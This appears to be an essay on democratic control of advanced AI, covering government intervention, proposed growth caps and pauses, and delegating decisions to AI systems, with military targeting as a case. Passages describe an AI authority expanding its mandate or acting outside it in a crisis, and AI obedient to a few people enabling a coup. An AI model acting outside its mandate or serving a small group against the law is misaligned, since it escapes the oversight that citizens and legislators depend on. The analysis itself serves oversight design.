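In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects governments to take more control of AI despite criticism, because the security risks are real and developers can offer only partial assurances. Leicht therefore would focus on dividing that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside experts.

Some government control over AI companies is informal. According to Leicht, American officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its restricted programmes and told OpenAI to delay a series of models. No specific law required the companies to comply, but they did because they were afraid of provoking something worse. The public hasn't consented to a decision just because a company complies with it, and courts have little to review when the request is informal.

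A recent executive order formalises part of this arrangement. According to Leicht, it assigns the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, to define which models are a national security matter. Officials who test models before release could delay one by taking longer over the tests. If the results are classified, hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether the delay was justified.

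Outside evaluators would make such decisions easier to contest. Leicht hopes they can become so good at testing models that governments have little excuse to move the work into secret agencies. He would also like an investigative body similar to the one for American transport accidents, which can demand evidence but can't regulate. Evaluators can improve the evidence, but they are unelected and so can't consent on the public's behalf.

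Congress can act before a crisis, and Leicht wants it to pass at least a modest law soon. A quick law may be worse than a carefully prepared one, but laws passed late or in reaction to a crisis, such as the PATRIOT Act, have often given the executive more power. Posner and Vermeule would expect Congress to wait for the crisis. AI may be a partial exception, because smaller incidents have already given legislators information and a motive to act.

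### Inaction as a decision

If officials do nothing, people still have to live with someone's decision, often a private developer's. Suppose the minister concludes that nobody has authorised a suspension and leaves the faulty model online. Everyone who depends on the grid then bears a risk that the developer chose for them, even if they refuse to use the model. An open-weight release can do even worse on the five tests, because it may have been released without any representative's authorisation, the people it endangers get no hearing, and nobody can recall the files.

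The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues in *Democracy Won't Help*, a reply to Scarry, that the United States won't stop genocide in places like Rwanda if every risky use of American forces needs a declaration of war and democratic approval in advance. The victims have no vote in Congress, so waiting for its approval doesn't secure their consent. People in other countries who depend on an AI model are in a similar position when American officials or companies decide what happens to it.

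Defenders of restraint can answer that legislatures often leave things to private choice on purpose. Free societies let people publish and sell most things without permission, and a company can't imprison anyone who ignores it. This answer is good if legislators considered the risk and accepted it, but much weaker if they never reached the question. If the argument about decision time is right, that will happen more often.

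However, the minister doesn't gain democratic consent just because the developer lacks it. Official powers also tend to outlast the events that justified them, and the next minister may be less careful. When authority is unclear, officials should choose the course that best preserves the legislature's ability to decide. For an open-weight release, that means a short delay, if the law allows one, while parliament meets. The faulty grid model is a harder case because it is already online, and either suspending it or leaving it alone could do lasting harm. The minister could restrict it to vetted users and recall parliament that week.

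## Slowing AI development or letting AI decide

Recalling parliament for a week helps only if the response to the danger can wait that long. Governments could slow AI development so that more responses can wait. Or they could keep their own procedures for the large questions and let AI systems settle the urgent ones within limits that people set.

### Limits on the rate of growth

In the project list for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests that the world's economy and technology should probably never grow faster than some maximum rate, perhaps five times the 2023 pace. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2023, so the cap would allow roughly 15% a year, enough to double the economy every five years. A century of progress would take 20 years, which is the slow end of the range Cotra would like.

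The cap would still leave lawmakers behind. The hypothetical law takes 18.1 months with AI help, and at five times the old pace, 7.5 years' worth of change would happen in that time. To keep up as well as government did at the old pace, lawmakers would have to finish in six months, or in one month if change came 30 times as fast.

Economic growth is also a poor measure of danger. Statisticians publish the figures months late, and a laboratory can design a dangerous pathogen without noticeably raising them. Countries would also argue over which of them had to hold back under a worldwide cap.

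The SAFE AI Act would limit AI development directly. Its sponsors published an outline in November and released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

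Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally, so the act would cover unreleased research models, which the Kill Switch Act does not. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violators would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules.

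Like Anthropic's threshold, a limit on capabilities would be only as precise as the measurements behind it. Chips and research agents are easier to count, but a limit on them would have to be severe. In Cotra's economic model, regulators would have to cut research labour to a quarter of its level to halve algorithmic progress. Even then, training hardware would keep improving the models. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, halving algorithmic progress would reduce the gain from ninefold to about 5.2-fold, which is three quarters of the normal pace.

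Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they see a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This would cap AI's capability, but AI could still reach the cap very quickly. They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the cap presumably lies some way above today's models, and a developer loses little by supporting it now.

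### Pausing at human level

Some supporters of slowing down would pause AI development when AI reaches roughly human ability. By then, governments would have useful AI labour, people could still check much of its work, and politicians would have seen enough to take the subject seriously. The pause could last much longer than the month MacAskill proposes for a convention.

But AI may not reach human level at everything at once. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. If the pause began only when AI met that whole definition, AI might already be far better than people at AI research, and the intelligence explosion could be well under way. If the pause began when AI matched people at AI research, the AI available to advise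 governments during the pause might still be poor at policy. Anyone who mainly wants to prevent the explosion should prefer the pause that starts when AI matches people at AI research.

Developers could also run more copies of the paused model. At the hardware growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a two-year pause would allow about six times as many copies. These could keep speeding up other technology, and the extra hardware would make possible a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. A pause would therefore need limits on hardware or on how developers use it.

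### What extra time is worth

The first extra months may be the most useful. People usually solve the easier problems first, and even a short delay helps those whom events would otherwise have taken by surprise. A simple way to express this is to let the value of time grow with its logarithm:

V = k log T,

where T is how long the intelligence explosion lasts and k is a constant. Doubling T always adds the same value, k log 2. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year is therefore worth as much as stretching it from ten years to 20, even though the longer extension requires 20 times as much delay. On this view, campaigners with limited influence should try hardest to get the first six months.

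The formula breaks down for very short periods, since it also makes going from one day to two equally valuable, and no parliament could do much with the extra day. It also assumes that people can use time in small pieces. Legislators who need 18.1 months to pass a law can't finish it in six months or a year, but they can in two years. If they have already debated a draft, six months may be enough. Preparation could therefore make a short pause far more valuable.

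People who want a pause of several decades have a different objection. A good outcome may require solving every one of several problems. Suppose there are four independent problems, each with an even chance of being solved with no extra time, and that each extra decade halves the chance of failing at each one. The chances of solving all four are then as follows.

| Extra time | One particular problem solved | All four solved |
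|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds only half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more than the first for all four together (27 percentage points against 25). A long pause might bring other large gains late, for example if people found ways to become more intelligent or came to understand AI well enough to make a good decision about it.

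Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth. The answer has little effect on what a government should do first, because it can't pause for 20 years without pausing for one. It matters more when the first pause is about to end. Someone who believes the logarithm would ask for another six months only if the extension had few downsides, while someone who believes the table would push hard for it.

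### Inspections, rivals and delayed cures

A country is unlikely to slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals have done the same. Finnveden calls such verification a big open problem. Engineers might design chips so that inspectors could tell which ones can train AI. Rivals might watch each other closely, or build advanced AI in a joint project, though each would fear leaks and sabotage. Spies have often detected large operations, so they should be able to help find data centres. A better algorithm is much easier to hide because it fits on a laptop, so an agreement would be easier to enforce on hardware than on algorithms.

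Finnveden also proposes a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion. Under this norm, no company or country could start one unless somebody else already had or most other countries agreed. Governments wouldn't have to measure growth precisely, but the first exception is dangerous because a rival government could already use METR's assessment of Anthropic to say that an American company had gone first.

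A country can't slow down alone for long. A leader that is eight months ahead and halves its pace would lose its lead in 16 months to a rival working at full speed, about two months before the 18.1-month law would be ready. But the rival may depend on copying the leader's models, in which case it would slow down too.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, including drugs for people who are ill now. The size of the delay depends on how quickly AI's results are adopted, which is disputed. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that clinical trials and hospitals limit the pace, a six-month pause in AI research might hardly delay any treatments, though it would also do less to slow the changes that lawmakers have to keep up with. If AI starts producing cures quickly, each month of delay would do much more harm. A limit on AI research is still less wasteful than Finnveden's cap, which would apply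 equally to a cancer drug and a new weapon.

Governments would also need time to agree on a slowdown. If AI kept improving at twice its old pace, it would make three years' worth of progress during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait alone. Hashim and colleagues mention a Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, but that president does not take office until January 2029.

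### From advice to authority

A government that can't slow AI enough could let AI systems make some decisions. How much power a system has depends on what happens when nobody responds to it. In the grid case, an AI adviser recommends a suspension, and nothing changes until the minister signs. A system that can act subject to a veto restricts the faulty model at once, and the restriction stands unless the minister cancels it. A system that holds authority makes the final decision, and the minister can change the result only by taking away the system's power. Such a system differs from a fully automatic rule because it judges the case instead of applying a result lawmakers chose earlier.

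A right of veto has little effect without time to use it. If a system issues 200 orders a day and a committee can consider only ten, the other 190 take effect unread. The committee could legally cancel any of them, but in practice the system makes the final decision on 95% of the orders.

A program's advice can also become the decision in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let the program inform sentences but not determine them, and required that judges be warned about its limitations. The developer kept its method secret, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. A judge who has five minutes for each sentence, rather than an afternoon, has much less to base a decision on if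 they set the score aside.

Bullock and colleagues use an older scheme that sorts government AI by whether it gathers and simplifies data, supports decisions, or acts autonomously. Under this scheme, narrower AI should act autonomously only on clear, repetitive and fairly simple decisions. Even these can go badly when automated. For example, the American tax agency automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software. These claimants are audited at a high rate, and Black single mothers are especially affected. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

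They also describe a case in which a model's advice wasn't enough. A fraud-detection model correctly identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. Letting the model freeze a suspicious firm's tax refunds for a week would have avoided this problem, and an official could have lifted the freeze if the firm turned out to be real.

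Bullock and colleagues expect strong pressure to give AGI most government work once it exists. They imagine several AI agents doing a policy analyst's job by checking regulations, reading case law and asking outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject the agents' combined recommendation.

They worry about what this would do to free societies, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens and one too weak to govern. AI could let a few leaders run the whole state. Finnveden points out that anyone planning a coup has until now needed subordinates, who might refuse to take part, whereas AI systems could be obedient to a few people. Finnveden proposes that governments decide in advance what these systems should do when their orders conflict with the law, train them accordingly, and stop small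 groups from retraining them.

Keeping AI out of government is also risky, because the state may become too weak to enforce its laws if companies and criminals use AGI while officials don't. Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with human judgement, starting with experiments, ideally at the local level.

The social network X already gives software some authority of this kind. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and a published algorithm decides which notes to show, favouring those supported by people of different political views. Nobody has to approve each note. A bad note does limited damage before somebody removes it, but a wrong decision to cut off a hospital would be much harder to undo.

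### Authority that nobody can check

Rost considers a much more powerful system, which far exceeds any person or institution in many areas of government. It would have authority over a defined subject, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People could override or dissolve it, and its mandate would need periodic renewal. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. Such an arrangement is acceptable only if six conditions all hold.

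| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power, even if it never abuses it | Fails, and needs new political theory |
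| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

The finding on legitimacy depends on a distinction between reasoning that people can't see and reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help with steps that no human mind can follow. Rost expects such steps because the system's advantage comes from them. Rost also takes from the philosopher David Estlund the point that being right doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

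Rost's most useful observation is that checks on power can fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. If three independent checks each miss a fifth of serious mistakes, only 0.8% of those mistakes get past all three. But if every check depends on people understanding the same incomprehensible system, all three may miss the same fifth.

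The system's limited mandate would probably grow as well. Legislators who saw it do well at one task would give it others. In a crisis it might act outside its mandate, and if it succeeded, legislators would probably approve afterwards. Many problems also extend beyond any one mandate, so an AI that inspects treaty compliance could find good reasons to start regulating chip factories.

Rost anticipates the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler nobody can understand, and replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and emergency powers. This is a fair defence of the standards, but it is little help in judging AI systems that are only somewhat better than their overseers, which governments will have to consider first.

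People might judge those systems by results, as they judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. This works best for frequent decisions with clear outcomes. After 299 similar decisions without a serious mistake, an official could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 will go wrong. Software that spots fraudulent invoices could build that record in a morning, but a system that decides whether to suspend AI models in a national emergency would need 299 years if there were one emergency a year.

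### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers some evidence about how humans approve decisions at high speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

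One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

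Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

The strike doesn't prove that AI made the mistake, because officers with an outdated map could have chosen the same building without any software, as armies have done before. But it does show that people learn little from hearing that a human made the final decision. That would be true of an officer who studied recent photographs for an hour and of one who clicked a button after ten seconds. Either officer would also satisfy the reported understanding between the United States and China that humans must stay involved in military decisions.

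Many officers can work at once, so the average of 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target either. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift each for about 42 officers. An army can therefore speed up its strikes and still approve them carefully, up to a point, by assigning more people. A cabinet can't do this with the grid order, because its members have to consider the same question together.

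### Approval with no time to disagree

Approval is useful mainly because the person may say no. If 20 of the 1,000 recommended strikes were mistakes, officers with half an hour per strike might catch ten, and officers with 90 seconds might catch one. These numbers are invented, but a government could measure the real catch rate by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many get through. If officers approve nearly all of the planted mistakes, their approval protects hardly anyone.

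A human check that doesn't work may even do harm. The public hears that a person is in charge and worries less, and designers may rely on the check. After a disaster, investigators can blame an officer who had no realistic chance of preventing it. The officer's signature records who was on duty, but it doesn't make the decision as legitimate as one that a responsible person has weighed.

More staff can't help when a single decision must be made within seconds, as in Rozenshtein's scenario of a cyberattack before dawn. People then have to set limits on the automated system beforehand and review what it did afterward. They could let a defensive system block hostile traffic or isolate part of its own network, because engineers can reverse these steps in the morning. They should not let it attack another country's power grid, which could kill patients there and start a war before anyone could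 intervene.

For decisions that allow minutes or hours, the default matters most. If a strike goes ahead unless an officer objects, a shortage of time makes the strike more likely. Requiring an officer's approval makes waiting more likely instead, though commanders may then press officers to approve faster. Officers need to be able to refuse without first proving that the software is wrong, and someone should slow the system down when recommendations arrive faster than officers can check them.

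The power-grid minister could use the same arrangement. An AI system that detects the fault at night could restrict the model to vetted hospitals and grid operators, with an engineer on duty who can lift the restriction at any time. The restriction would expire at noon unless the minister renewed it, so the minister would have the morning to read the evidence and call the hospitals' association.
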